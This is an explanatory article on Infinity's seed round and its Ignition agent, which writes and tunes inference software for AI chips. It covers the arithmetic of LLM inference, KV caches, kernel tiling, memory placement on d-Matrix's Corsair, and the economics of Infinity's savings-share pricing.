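# Infinity's $15 million seed round and its plan to make any AI chip run AI models

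## What does a new AI chip need before it can run a language model?

On 20 July 2026, Infinity, a San Francisco start-up, announced a $15 million seed round to develop Ignition, an AI agent that writes the low-level software a chip needs to run trained AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Infinity raises $15M to run AI inference on any chipset* (2026) reported that the company is trying to solve an old problem for Nvidia's would-be competitors, whose software is less mature than Nvidia's even when their hardware is competitive.

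Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Inference is using the finished model to produce that output, as happens every time somebody sends a chatbot a question. Both consist mostly of multiplying large matrices and normally run on accelerators, chips for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known.

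Multiplying matrices quickly is only part of what a chip must do to run a language model. *Advancing Full-Model AI Inference on Corsair with Infinity* (2026), from d-Matrix, a chipmaker that works with Infinity, lists the rest: attention, normalization, communication between compute units, memory movement, token sampling, and maintaining the model's state from one token to the next. If any of these steps is slow, the whole answer takes longer.

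### One request, from prompt to answer

When someone sends a chatbot a question, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Infinity tested its software against other software on an Nvidia chip using Qwen3-8B, a freely downloadable model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The model's vocabulary has 151,936 entries, according to Qwen's configuration file. It turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes the vectors through 36 layers.

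Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions, which lets earlier words influence later ones. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately, with more matrix multiplications. Small operations run in between, such as normalization, which keeps the numbers in a workable range.

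*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides the work on a request into two phases, which engineers usually call prefill and decode. During prefill, every token of the prompt is already available, so the chip can process them all at once by multiplying whole matrices together, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Prefill ends with a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. A sampling step then picks one entry as the first token of the answer, usually by a random draw that favours the likely ones.

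Decode produces the remaining tokens one by one. The model needs the fourth token before it can start on the fifth, so the chip cannot process the tokens of an answer in parallel as it does with a prompt. Each step sends one vector through all 36 layers and then samples the next token, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the answer grows, so the software stores them in a KV (key-value) cache and computes only those of the newest token at each step. Without the cache, the chip would have to process the entire text again for every new token. But the chip has to hold a growing block of cached data for each conversation and retrieve it a few milliseconds later.

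Speed is measured by latency and throughput, and improving one often worsens the other. Latency is how long a user waits for the first token, which depends mostly on prefill, or between later tokens. Throughput is the number of tokens produced per second across all requests, and it largely determines the cost of each token.

### What limits the speed

During decode the chip does very little arithmetic for each byte it moves. To produce one token it has to bring every weight from memory to the arithmetic units, where it uses that weight for one multiplication and one addition. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts the simplest case, one chip and short texts, into a formula:

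time per token = max( p × N / B , 2 × N × b / C )

N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, and B is the memory bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second the chip can move between memory and its arithmetic units. The chip handles b requests together and can do C arithmetic operations per second. The left-hand term is the time it takes to read the weights, and the right-hand term is the time it takes to do the arithmetic. A chip can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

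Qwen3-8B, for example, has 8.2 billion weights, according to Qwen's model card. The server version of Nvidia's H100, a GPU common in data centres, has 80 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia's data sheet. At one byte per weight, the chip takes about 2.4 milliseconds to read all 8.2 GB, which limits a single request to about 410 tokens per second. Qwen distributes the weights at two bytes each, which roughly halves that limit.

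The arithmetic for that token takes far less time. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) puts the H100's theoretical peak at 1,979 trillion operations per second for ordinary matrices of one-byte numbers. (Nvidia advertises twice that rate, for matrices with a fixed pattern of zeros.) At the lower rate, 16.4 billion operations take less than a hundredth of a millisecond. A chip that serves one user at a time therefore leaves its arithmetic units idle for more than 99% of each step.

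Batching 64 requests lets the chip read each weight once and use it 64 times. The step still takes about 2.4 milliseconds but yields 64 tokens, so the cap rises to about 26,000 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes half a millisecond, still well below the reading time. In Erdil's formula, the reading and arithmetic times become equal at around 295 requests. Beyond that, a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without increasing throughput. The H100's ceiling for this model is therefore several times higher than the cap for 64 requests.

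Prefill behaves like a very large batch. A 1,000-token prompt needs about 8 milliseconds of arithmetic at the theoretical peak, compared with 2.4 milliseconds to read the weights. Generating a 1,000-token answer for one user takes at least 2.4 seconds, because the chip has to read the weights again for each token.

This leaves out the KV cache, which Erdil's simplest case can ignore because it assumes short texts. In practice, the chip must also read each request's cache at every step, and batching does not help much because each conversation normally has its own cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number, where heads are the parallel parts into which a layer divides its attention. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, so the cache grows by 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728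 numbers per token, or about 147 kilobytes at two bytes each. It would be four times as large if the model did not share each key-value head among four query heads. Kwon and colleagues calculated 800 kilobytes per token for OPT, an older model with 13 billion weights.

Even so, the cache soon outweighs the model. With 64 requests of about 870 tokens each, the chip reads as many bytes of cache as of weights, and the cap halves. Adding the cache to the weights and dividing by the bandwidth gives these ceilings for a batch of 64:

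| Tokens of context per request | Tokens per second, cache at two bytes per number | Tokens per second, cache at one byte per number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weights only) | 26,100 | 26,100 |
| 1,000 | 12,200 | 16,600 |
| 4,000 | 4,700 | 7,900 |
| 8,000 | does not fit in 80 GB | 4,700 |

A throughput figure therefore means little without the batch size, the length of the texts and the number format.

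The ceilings are also approximate. A decode step reads only a few rows of the table that turns tokens into vectors, and leaving that table out of the calculation would raise the single-request ceiling from 410 to about 440. Speculative decoding can raise the limit further. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. Gschwind writes in *AI: It's All About Inference Now* that speedups of two times or more are common. For ordinary decoding, though, the bandwidth calculation is a good test of the software. If a chip runs far below its ceiling, better code can probably close part of the gap.

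### The inference engine

The calculation assumed a full batch of 64. Keeping the batch full is the job of the inference engine, the program that takes in requests, groups them, manages memory and calls the code that does the arithmetic.

Requests arrive at different times and vary in length, so current engines regroup them after every step. When a request finishes, it leaves the batch and a new one takes its place. Engineers call this continuous batching. An engine that waited for 64 requests, ran them together and waited for the longest to finish would waste much of the chip's capacity.

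Memory is harder to manage because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. Earlier engines reserved one continuous block of memory per request, large enough for the longest text the model allowed. Kwon and colleagues found that between 20% and 38% of that space held real data in the systems they tested. Qwen3-8B's configuration allows 40,960 tokens, so the same policy would reserve about 6 GB of cache per request at two bytes per number. After loading the weights, an H100 would have room for eleven requests, even if each was only a paragraph long.

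Kwon and colleagues' solution was paged attention, which borrows from how operating systems manage memory. The engine divides the cache into small blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens, and allocates a block only when a request needs it. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, and the engine tracks their locations in a table. Requests that begin with the same text can share blocks. This almost eliminates wasted memory, so the engine can fit more requests in each batch. The researchers built an engine called vLLM on this idea and measured two to four times the throughput of the best earlier systems at the same latency.

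vLLM is now the usual open-source yardstick for inference speed. The venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in a company that vLLM's maintainers founded, estimates in a16z's *Investing in Inferact* that the engine is running on more than 400,000 GPUs at any moment. It is not tied to Nvidia. When a new Qwen model with 2.4 trillion weights came out in August, vLLM (2026) announced support from the first day on both Nvidia and AMD chips.

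Paged attention changes the arithmetic code as well as the bookkeeping, because the attention code has to collect keys and values from scattered blocks. Somebody has to write that code for each kind of chip, including any new one.

### From the engine down to the kernel

A kernel is a small program that does the arithmetic for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a normalization, across an accelerator's many units at once. Producing one token requires running a long sequence of kernels. Programmers can also fuse several operations into one kernel, so that intermediate results stay in the chip's fast memory instead of going to main memory and back. When memory traffic limits speed, this can help more than faster arithmetic.

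Modular's *Kernel optimization for LLM inference*, a handbook from a company that sells inference software, describes two ways to get kernels. Engineers can write them by hand, which gives full control but requires detailed knowledge of the chip, or they can use a compiler, a program that translates a general description of the model into instructions for a particular chip. Compilers save labour but may lag behind hand-written kernels when a model contains something new. The kernels limit how fast inference can run, even when the engine above them is well designed.

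The software stack includes more than the engine, compiler and kernels. *MLIR Graph Compiler for In-Memory Inference Computing* (Srivastava, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a slide deck by engineers at d-Matrix, shows the full stack for the company's Corsair accelerator. Before any request arrives, a front end imports the model from PyTorch, the library most researchers use to define their models. Quantization tools convert the weights to smaller number formats. The compiler decides where each matrix will sit in memory and links its output to kernels from a library. Once the system is live, the engine admits requests and forms batches, a runtime loads the compiled program and starts it on the chip, and a driver and firmware pass the commands to the hardware. The stack also includes debuggers for finding errors and profilers for measuring where the time goes.

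Nvidia provides these foundations through CUDA, the programming platform for its GPUs. CUDA includes an extended form of C++ for writing kernels, a compiler, a runtime, debuggers, profilers, and large libraries of tuned kernels for common operations. Nvidia has developed it over nearly two decades, and most inference software was built on it. An engineer who runs vLLM on an H100 rarely has to think about these layers. A company with a new chip has to supply all of them or adapt software written for other hardware.

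### Why a kernel for one chip does not serve another

The most obvious reason is the instruction set, the list of basic commands a chip can carry out. Nvidia's compiler turns a CUDA kernel into commands for Nvidia GPUs, which a Corsair can't run because it has a different instruction set. Translation could in principle solve this, and sometimes does for chips that resemble Nvidia's. But a translated kernel may still run slowly, because its design also depends on the chip's memory.

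A kernel for matrix multiplication cuts the matrices into tiles, loads a few into fast on-chip memory, and does as much work on them as possible before it fetches more. The best tile size depends on how much fast memory there is, how many units share it and how quickly main memory can refill it. The H100 has 80 GB of main memory at 3.35 terabytes per second. AMD's MI300X has 192 GB at 5.3 terabytes per second, with a 256-megabyte cache between main memory and the faster on-chip memory, according to LMSYS (2026), the group behind the inference engine SGLang. Corsair differs even more because it does multiplications inside the memory itself. Srivastava and colleagues list placing data across its memory levels among their compiler's main challenges. Tiles that suit one of these chips may leave another waiting for data, or may not fit in its fast memory.

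LMSYS also shows how much tuning for a particular chip can help. With optimizations for the MI300X, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights produced its first token 1.67 times as fast on the same hardware, and each later token 2.12 times as fast. That gain is larger than many chipmakers get from a new generation of chips.

Chips also differ in the number formats they support. The H100 can multiply one-byte numbers directly, but Nvidia's data sheet for it lists no four-bit format. Newer models often come in four-bit versions too, which halve the memory traffic of one-byte versions on chips that can use them. Corsair uses block floating point, in which a group of numbers shares one scale factor. A kernel has to unpack, multiply and add numbers in whatever format the chip supports, and each format rounds a little differently. The same model can therefore give slightly different results on two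 chips even when both kernels are correct, which makes errors harder to spot.

Even after a chip has a complete set of kernels, new models can require more. The large Qwen model that vLLM supported in August has 92 layers, and 69 of them use linear attention, a variant that takes less compute and needs different kernels from ordinary attention. vLLM could run the model on the first day only because the model reused the design of an earlier Qwen model. Engineers have traditionally written and tuned kernels for each combination of chip and model architecture, so the work grows with the number of chips multiplied by the number of architectures.

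## Who is behind Infinity, what were the terms, and how does it get paid?

Jeremy Nixon, a former AI researcher at Google Brain, founded Infinity in August 2025 to have an AI agent do this work. When the company announced its seed round eleven months later, it had 26 employees, according to The Next Web's *This startup raised $15M to break Nvidia’s tightest grip on AI*. By then, the company had named one chip partner, d-Matrix.

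### Nixon's path to Infinity

Nixon studied applied mathematics, computer science and economics at Harvard, according to Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers*, a podcast episode about him. Deep Tech Week's speaker biography, *Jeremy Nixon*, describes his research at Google Brain on how far people can trust a neural network's output. One topic was calibration, meaning whether predictions made with, for example, 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

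In 2022 Nixon co-founded AGI House, a San Francisco "hacker house" for AI developers, named after artificial general intelligence. According to Infinity's announcement, the community has launched hundreds of start-ups and projects, and Nixon co-founded houses in both San Francisco and Hillsborough, a wealthy suburb. *The techbro turf war over AI's most hardcore hacker house* (2024), a Forbes article, described the two houses as feuding over the right to the AGI House name. Nixon had started the San Francisco house, while Rocky Yu, another start-up founder, ran the one in Hillsborough.

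Nixon's earlier project Omega has more bearing on Infinity. According to The Next Web, he told TechCrunch that he is obsessed with "automated invention". Omega was an attempt at this, a program that invents machine-learning algorithms and scores them. PyPI's *Omega*, the download page for an early version, cites a 2024 paper by Nixon and compares two of the invented algorithms with a standard one on six datasets. Both beat the standard algorithm on every dataset, often by a wide margin. But all eighteen scores in the table are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that each test used only 36 examples. A single example would then change a score by almost three percentage points.

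Nixon and Singh (2026), in *OMEGA*, describe a later version built on language models. It works in four steps:

1. A language model receives a list of known algorithms and research principles and proposes ten changes to each algorithm. People can also submit ideas.
2. The model turns each idea into a Python program with a standard interface.
3. If the program crashes, the error message goes back to the model for repair, up to a fixed number of attempts.
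4. Omega runs the surviving programs on 20 datasets. On each one, the most accurate program gets 1, the least accurate gets 0, and the rest fall in between. The final score is the average.

The best program scored 0.9474, and the random forest from scikit-learn, a popular free library, came eleventh with 0.9285. The top three programs came from human prompts. The winner uses stacking, a technique that Nixon and Singh trace to 1992. It trains three ordinary classifiers and then a fourth that learns to combine their answers.

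The best idea from a language model, DirectionalForest, scored 0.9350. It multiplies each input variable by 1, −1 or 0 before growing decision trees. A decision tree splits data at a threshold, and flipping a variable's sign only mirrors the threshold, so the tree can make the same splits as before. The method therefore has an effect only when it removes a variable by multiplying it by zero. DirectionalForest's small lead over the standard forest probably has other causes. The published code trains each tree on all the data, while a standard forest uses random samples. Also, the best of dozens of programs will look good partly by luck when the same 20 datasets are used to select and grade them.

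Nixon and Singh also tried one round of self-improvement, in which a language model rewrote either its original prompt or its code. For three of the four models, rewriting the prompt helped more. Claude's average score rose from 0.770 to 0.859 with new prompts and to 0.818 with new code. Grok's fell from 0.778 to 0.763 with new prompts.

Ignition writes, runs, repairs and scores chip software in a similar loop. Speed is probably a better target than accuracy on a fixed set of examples, because engineers can easily measure it again on new inputs. But the loop will still keep whatever scores well, even if the idea behind it doesn't make sense.

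### The seed round

Infinity raised $15 million at a post-money valuation of $100 million. A post-money valuation includes the new cash, so the investors valued the company at $85 million before the deal and received about 15% of it.

*Infinity Raises $15 Million in Seed Funding*, the announcement republished by Barchart, names no lead investor. It credits Touring Capital with "significant participation" and also lists Principal Venture Partners, executives at major chip companies, researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and other angel investors (individuals investing their own money). Nixon is one of the angel investors. The announcement doesn't name the chip executives, and their personal investments don't show that their employers have bought anything from Infinity.

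Touring is a young firm with some background in chips. Samir Kumar, Nagraj Kashyap and Priya Saiprasad started it in 2023, according to Garfinkle's *Touring Capital, founded by ex-M12 and SoftBank investors, closes $330 million* (2025). All three had worked at M12, Microsoft's venture fund, and Kumar and Kashyap had also worked at the investment arm of the chipmaker Qualcomm. Even if Touring supplied the whole $15 million, it invested less than 5% of its $330 million fund. The round is also small for this field. Inferact, founded by vLLM's maintainers, raised a $150 million seed round in January at a valuation of $800 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026).

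Infinity plans to spend the money on Ignition, more engineers and its work with chip companies. It reported "millions of dollars" in annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of income that a company expects to repeat, from chip design partnerships. Start-ups often calculate ARR by multiplying a recent month by twelve, so a company less than a year old can report millions without having collected that much. "Millions" could also mean $2 million, which would make the valuation 50 times ARR, or $9 million, which would make it 11 times.

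The announcement refers to more than one partnership but calls d-Matrix the first live one. In its own post two days later, d-Matrix confirmed the collaboration and credited Infinity for the speed of the work, but gave no payment terms. In August, Infinity published a second release, which Barchart carried as *Infinity's Agentic Tools Get AI Chips Inference-Ready in Days*. It describes new tools for d-Matrix's chip and again mentions talks with other major chip companies, without naming them. d-Matrix still plans to work with Nvidia's technology and will connect its accelerators through NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed link between chips, according to Nvidia.

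### A fifth of the savings

Infinity charges no upfront licence fee. Nixon told SiliconANGLE that the company's optimization agreements generally give it about 20% of the customer's savings on additional computing purchases. To calculate the savings, Infinity and the customer agree on a baseline speed and measure how far the new software exceeds it.

This appeals to customers because they owe nothing if Ignition fails to make their chips faster. Infinity bears the cost of the work until there are savings to share. AutoInference, a Toronto start-up that launched on 1 December, also ties its price to the computing bill it promises to reduce, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AutoInference sells the inference-tuning loop as software* (2026).

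The word "additional" limits what Infinity can collect. Read literally, it means a company with steady demand could run the faster software on chips it already owns, buy nothing new and pay no fee. Infinity therefore needs customers whose demand is growing.

For a customer that does buy chips, the fee works out as:

fee = 20% × price per chip × (chips needed at the baseline speed − chips needed at the tuned speed)

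Suppose a company needs to produce 1 million tokens per second and pays $30,000 per chip. After tuning, each chip produces 20,000 tokens per second, so the company needs 50 chips, which cost $1.5 million. The fee depends on how fast the two sides agree that the chips would have been without Infinity:

| | Baseline of 14,900 tokens per second | Baseline of 1,400 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed at the baseline speed | 68 | 715 |
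| Chips needed after tuning | 50 | 50 |
| Purchases avoided | $540,000 | $19,950,000 |
| Infinity's fee | $108,000 | $3,990,000 |
| Customer's total bill, chips and fee | $1,608,000 | $5,490,000 |

The customer, demand and prices are invented, but the speeds come from Infinity's test on an Nvidia H100. Its software started at about 1,400 tokens per second and ended above 20,000, which the company says is 34% faster than vLLM. That implies vLLM ran at about 14,900 tokens per second.

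The customer gets the same software and the same 50 chips in both cases, but the lower baseline makes the fee 37 times as large. The customer could instead have used vLLM, which is free, and bought 68 chips for $2.04 million. Compared with that option, hiring Infinity saves $432,000 under the higher baseline but costs $3.45 million more under the lower one.

Under this formula, the customer's total bill is always 80% of what the chips cost after tuning plus 20% of what they would have cost at the baseline speed. In this example, the bill equals the cost of using vLLM when the baseline is about 7,100 tokens per second per chip, which would require 140 chips. If the baseline is slower, the customer pays more than it would have by using vLLM, which is free to download.

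The higher baseline, however, leaves Infinity with modest revenue. With a 34% lead over the free engine, it earns $108,000 on a $1.5 million chip order, or about 7%. To collect $2 million a year at that rate, it would need customers who together spend about $28 million a year on chips.

### Choosing the baseline

A fair baseline is the speed the customer would have reached without Infinity. On an Nvidia GPU, that is normally the speed of the best free engine, regardless of how fast Ignition's first attempt ran. A low baseline can be fair for other chips that have no good free engine. If the owner's software already runs at 1,400 tokens per second on such a chip, an increase to 20,000 saves the owner a great deal of money.

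The formula can't be applied to a new chip with no working software, because the baseline is zero and no number of chips would meet the demand. The parties would need another baseline, such as the cost of doing the same work on Nvidia GPUs, or a different kind of payment. A chipmaker like d-Matrix sells its chips, so most of the savings on purchases would go to its customers. Infinity's announcement describes its income from chip partners only loosely, as a share of the performance gains and cost savings. The 20% formula may have produced little or none of the revenue that Infinity reports from design partnerships.

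The two sides also have to agree on the batch size, text length and number format for the measurement. A gain measured on short prompts may not hold for a customer who processes long documents. If engineers measured the baseline with two-byte weights and the new software with one-byte weights, Infinity would get credit for a gain that vLLM can also deliver.

Before the investment, Kumar, the Touring partner, told Garfinkle that the real problem with corporate AI projects is often evaluation, because companies don't settle what they want to achieve or how to measure it. When payment depends on results, a vague measurement leads to a dispute over the bill.

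### When the free engine improves

A baseline that is fair on the day of signing can go out of date within months, because other people keep speeding up free software. PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion* reports that new kernels raised vLLM's throughput in several tests of Qwen3 models with one-byte numbers, on Nvidia's H100 and newer B200. Infinity ran its own test with the same model family and number format, also on an H100. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a search for small delays in a model called MiniMax M3 on AMD's MI355X. A tiny delay in each layer adds up because it can recur tens of thousands of times in a single long answer.

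In the invented example, suppose that Infinity's software stays at 20,000 tokens per second while the free engine catches up. The contract can either update the baseline to match the free engine or freeze it at 14,900:

| Speed of the free engine, tokens per second | Chips needed with it | Fee if the baseline is updated | Fee if the baseline is frozen | Customer's gain from Infinity under the frozen fee |
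|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,900 | 68 | $108,000 | $108,000 | $432,000 |
| 16,390 (10% faster) | 62 | $72,000 | $108,000 | $252,000 |
| 17,880 (20% faster) | 56 | $36,000 | $108,000 | $72,000 |
| 19,370 (30% faster) | 52 | $12,000 | $108,000 | −$48,000 |

If the baseline is frozen, the customer pays for savings it could have had for free. Updating the baseline avoids this, but then a 10% improvement in the free engine cuts Infinity's fee by a third, even though Infinity's software works as well as it did when delivered.

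One compromise would be to remeasure the baseline whenever the customer orders more chips, since the fee applies only to new purchases. A neutral benchmark could help settle the number. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra high interactivity on Nvidia* describes InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that the firm continuously updates with results for leading models, engines and chips. A customer with an unusual model or workload would still need its own test.

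Infinity could protect its fee by making its own software faster at the same pace. That depends on whether Ignition can repeat the work cheaply, which it has to do for new models anyway. An Infinity representative said in a Hacker News discussion of the vLLM test that the software was so fast partly because Ignition had built the entire stack for one model. A customer that switches to another model loses that advantage until Ignition writes a new stack, and Infinity and the customer then have to agree on a new baseline.

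## How does Ignition write software for a chip?

Ignition tests how a chip behaves, writes a kernel, runs it, checks the output and measures the speed. If the new version is correct and faster, it replaces the old one. Ignition then records what worked and tries again. Infinity hasn't published the agent's code or its exact rule for keeping a version, so this outline is based on the company's releases and Nixon's interviews. Infinity says in its July release, carried by Barchart as *Infinity Raises $15 Million in Seed Funding to Build the Software Layer*, that performance data feeds into each new generation of code.

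Other groups use similar loops. *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes whole inference engines. Infinity says it adds tools for chips that few programmers have written code for.

### Finding out how the chip behaves

Language models' training data contains a lot of CUDA code but far less code for a chip like Corsair, which d-Matrix says has no established library of model implementations. An agent writing code for such a chip has to get the information it needs from other sources.

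One source of information about a chip is the software that already runs on it. SiliconANGLE reported that Infinity builds decompilers for proprietary instruction sets. A decompiler reverses a compiler's work, turning the chip's commands back into readable source code. An agent can edit this code and use it to learn how existing programs load data, multiply it and store the result. The recovered code is usually harder to read than the original because compilers discard comments and most names.

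Decompiled code doesn't show how long each instruction takes. Ignition has a profiler that measures this on the chip, along with memory behaviour, according to Infinity's August release on Barchart. Infinity doesn't explain how the measurements work, but engineers have a standard way to time instructions. They run the same instruction 1,000 times in a chain, with each run needing the previous result, and then 1,000 times with no run depending on another. If the chain takes 4,000 clock cycles and the independent runs take 1,000, each result takes four cycles to arrive, but the chip can start a new instruction every cycle. A good kernel therefore keeps at least four independent calculations going at once.

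An agent can probe memory in much the same way, by timing reads from larger and larger blocks of data. The time per byte jumps when a block spills from one level of memory into the next. With enough of these measurements, the agent can estimate a kernel's speed before running it and skip candidates that look far too slow.

An agent can also make a kernel much faster by trial and error alone. *Alibaba’s Qwen3.7-Max Ran Autonomously for 35 Hours on Unfamiliar Hardware* (Geryani, 2026) describes a test in which Alibaba gave its model a kernel to speed up on hardware it had never encountered. The model had only a task description, the existing kernel and a script that scored its attempts, with no documentation, profiling data or example kernels. Over 35 hours it made 1,158 tool calls and produced a kernel ten times as fast as the original. That speedup is less impressive if the original was slow,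 but the test suggests that a general-purpose model can run this kind of loop without Infinity's tools.

### One kernel and its tiles

Matrix multiplication shows what an agent can change in a kernel. In each layer, Qwen3-8B computes the query vectors by multiplying the tokens' vectors by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. With a 4,096-token prompt, the tokens' vectors form a matrix of the same size.

The result has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, and each entry needs 4,096 pairs of input values. A naive kernel would fetch both values in every pair from main memory, for a total of 2 × 4,096³ values, or 137 GB at one byte each. The two input matrices take up only 34 MB, but the kernel would read every value in them 4,096 times. On an H100, these reads would take 41 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's theoretical peak.

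Tiling cuts the traffic. The kernel divides the result into squares of 128 by 128 entries and works on one square at a time. To fill a square, it needs 128 rows of the first matrix and 128 columns of the second. It loads these in short sections, multiplies each section, and adds the products to running totals that stay next to the arithmetic units. Once a value is in fast memory, the kernel uses it 128 times before dropping it. The traffic therefore falls by a factor of 128, to 1.07 GB. In general, for square matrices with n rows and tiles t entries wide:

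bytes fetched = 2 × n³ × bytes per number / t

Larger tiles reduce traffic, but they need more room for the running totals, and there are fewer of them to divide among the chip's compute units. The table assumes that each running total takes four bytes, which is common even when each input takes one.

| Tile size | Data fetched | Time to fetch it on an H100 | Number of tiles | Running totals per tile |
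|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiling | 137 GB | 41 ms | – | – |
| 32 × 32 | 4.29 GB | 1.28 ms | 16,384 | 4 KB |
| 64 × 64 | 2.15 GB | 0.64 ms | 4,096 | 16 KB |
| 128 × 128 | 1.07 GB | 0.32 ms | 1,024 | 66 KB |
| 256 × 256 | 0.54 GB | 0.16 ms | 256 | 262 KB |
| 512 × 512 | 0.27 GB | 0.08 ms | 64 | 1,049 KB |

The H100 has 132 compute units, each with 262 KB of registers, its fastest memory. A tile of 256 by 256 would fill a unit's registers and leave no space for anything else the kernel has to keep there. Tiles of 512 by 512 wouldn't fit, and there would be only 64 of them, so more than half of the units would be idle.

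The fetch times are upper bounds because the H100 also has a 50 MB cache that can hold both of these matrices, so much of the repeated reading never reaches main memory. But reading from the cache also takes time, and larger matrices don't fit in it.

The calculation changes with the chip. By LMSYS' figures, AMD's MI300X has faster main memory and would fetch the 1.07 GB in 0.20 milliseconds instead of 0.32, so a smaller tile adds less time. The difference is more extreme on Corsair. *CORSAIR* (Bhoja, 2025), a talk by d-Matrix's chief technology officer, lists 2 GB of SRAM, which is fast memory on the chip itself, at 150 terabytes per second, and 256 GB of ordinary memory at 0.4 terabytes per second. Reading the same 1.07 GB would take 7 microseconds from SRAM and 2.7 milliseconds from ordinary memory. Doubling the tile size halves the traffic, while moving the data into SRAM makes each byte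 375 times as fast to read. The comparison is rough, because Corsair multiplies inside its memory, but it explains why Infinity's work on that chip centred on where to put the data.

Even two generations of Nvidia chips can need different kernels. PyTorch reported that matrix multiplication in the new vLLM kernels still needed more work for chips of the B200's generation.

The best tile also changes between prefill and decode on the same chip. During decode, the first matrix has one row per request instead of thousands, so a tile 128 rows high would be mostly empty. For MiniMax M3 on AMD's MI355X, vLLM's engineers used separate settings for large and small numbers of rows, which raised output by 7.8% to 9.4% in a test with long prompts. They also found that narrower tiles could help. After they split the model over eight chips, one of the matrices on each chip was only 1,536 columns wide.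 Tiles 128 columns wide would divide it into 12 pieces, far too few to keep a large chip busy when there are only a few rows, while tiles 32 columns wide would divide it into 48.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a kernel can use six sizes in each of three tile dimensions and four ways of loading data ahead of time. That makes 864 versions. *Outperforming vLLM and Llama.cpp on Gemma4-12B*, a post by CloudRift, which sells a competing system, counts 277 matrix shapes for one model on one graphics card. Testing every version for every shape would take about 239,000 runs, or nearly 28 days at ten seconds each.

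Programs called autotuners have searched such settings for years without a language model. An agent is more useful when the improvement requires different code, such as fusing two kernels, storing a matrix in another order, or replacing the method. These changes have no fixed list of options for an autotuner to try.

### Deciding where the data goes

For Corsair, Infinity has a compiler called MemoryScope. The chip's SRAM is split into many banks, each close to some of the compute units. According to the August release, the compiler searches for ways to arrange the data across them that meet three requirements. The data has to fit ("capacity" in Infinity's terms) and stay in place for as long as the model needs it ("lifecycle"), and it should be close to the units that use it ("locality").

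Tracking the lifecycle of temporary results saves memory because results needed at different times can share space. Suppose a program has four steps and produces three temporary results of 40 MB each. It needs the first during steps 1 and 2, the second during steps 2 and 3, and the third during steps 3 and 4. Giving each its own space would take 120 MB. But the program has finished with the first result before it creates the third, so the third can reuse the first's space, and the program needs only 80 MB. Infinity and d-Matrix used this kind of tracking to keep the model's weights in SRAM while reusing the space around them.

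MemoryScope also searches over ways of splitting the model among compute units. This choice and the placement of data in memory depend on each other, because splitting a matrix over more units leaves a smaller piece for each memory bank but may require more communication between units. Engineers have long worked out good arrangements by hand, but a compiler can repeat the search when the model changes.

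Reusing memory creates a new kind of bug. If the program writes the third result one step too early, it overwrites data it still needs, and the chip may keep running without an error message. Infinity pairs MemoryScope with a checker that examines the planned memory use before the code runs on the hardware. The checker can catch the mistake without using time on a scarce new chip, and it gives the agent a specific fault to repair.

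### Running, checking and timing

A kernel that passes the memory check can still calculate the wrong numbers. Nixon told SiliconANGLE that Infinity builds tools that check results bit for bit and detect overwritten memory. When a check fails, the agent has to find where the error began, which can be hard in a model with dozens of layers.

Ignition finds errors with a debugger that it operates itself. It sets breakpoints, which stop the program at a chosen place, and can read the chip's memory there during model loading, prefill or decode. If an agent has correct values from another machine, it can stop halfway through Qwen3-8B's 36 layers and compare the numbers to see which half contains the error. By halving the range each time, it can find the faulty layer in at most six stops. If prefill is correct but the first decode step is wrong, the KV cache is an obvious place to look.

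A human engineer uses a debugger in the same way, but Ignition can set the breakpoint, read the result, change the code and try again without waiting for a person to do each step.

The agent then measures speed. A faster kernel doesn't always make the model much faster. If a kernel takes up 10% of the time per token, doubling the kernel's speed cuts the time per token by only 5%. The agent therefore has to measure the whole model as well as its parts, and work on whatever takes longest.

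Infinity has given one example of this from its test with Qwen3-8B. According to a company representative, Ignition's first engine did not use paged attention, vLLM's way of storing the KV cache in small blocks. Ignition added its own version after finding that memory management was limiting the engine's performance. This meant changing both the engine and the attention kernel, which goes well beyond adjusting tile sizes. However, the method was published in 2023 and vLLM's code is public, so the agent had probably seen it in some form. Recognizing that a known solution fits a problem is useful and makes up most of engineering, but it is easier than inventing the solution.

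### What the people do

Nixon told SiliconANGLE that humans decide which tools Ignition should build, such as a memory layout compiler, and that Ignition then builds them. Infinity's July release gives people a larger role, describing "critical human steering" and collaborative input throughout the optimization process. But in the Q&A at the end of the same release, Infinity says Ignition works "without human kernel engineers". The Next Web wrote that engineers set the direction while the agent does the tedious work.

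These statements are consistent if a kernel engineer is someone who writes and tunes kernels by hand. Infinity's staff could then choose the tools, set the overall design and correct the agent without writing the kernels themselves. The statements conflict if "autonomously", which Infinity also uses in both releases, means that someone can give Ignition a new chip and come back later for the finished software. The August release repeats the stronger claim in its questions and answers, but its main text says only that the tools avoid the need for "a large team of specialized kernel engineers", which could still mean that a small team is needed.

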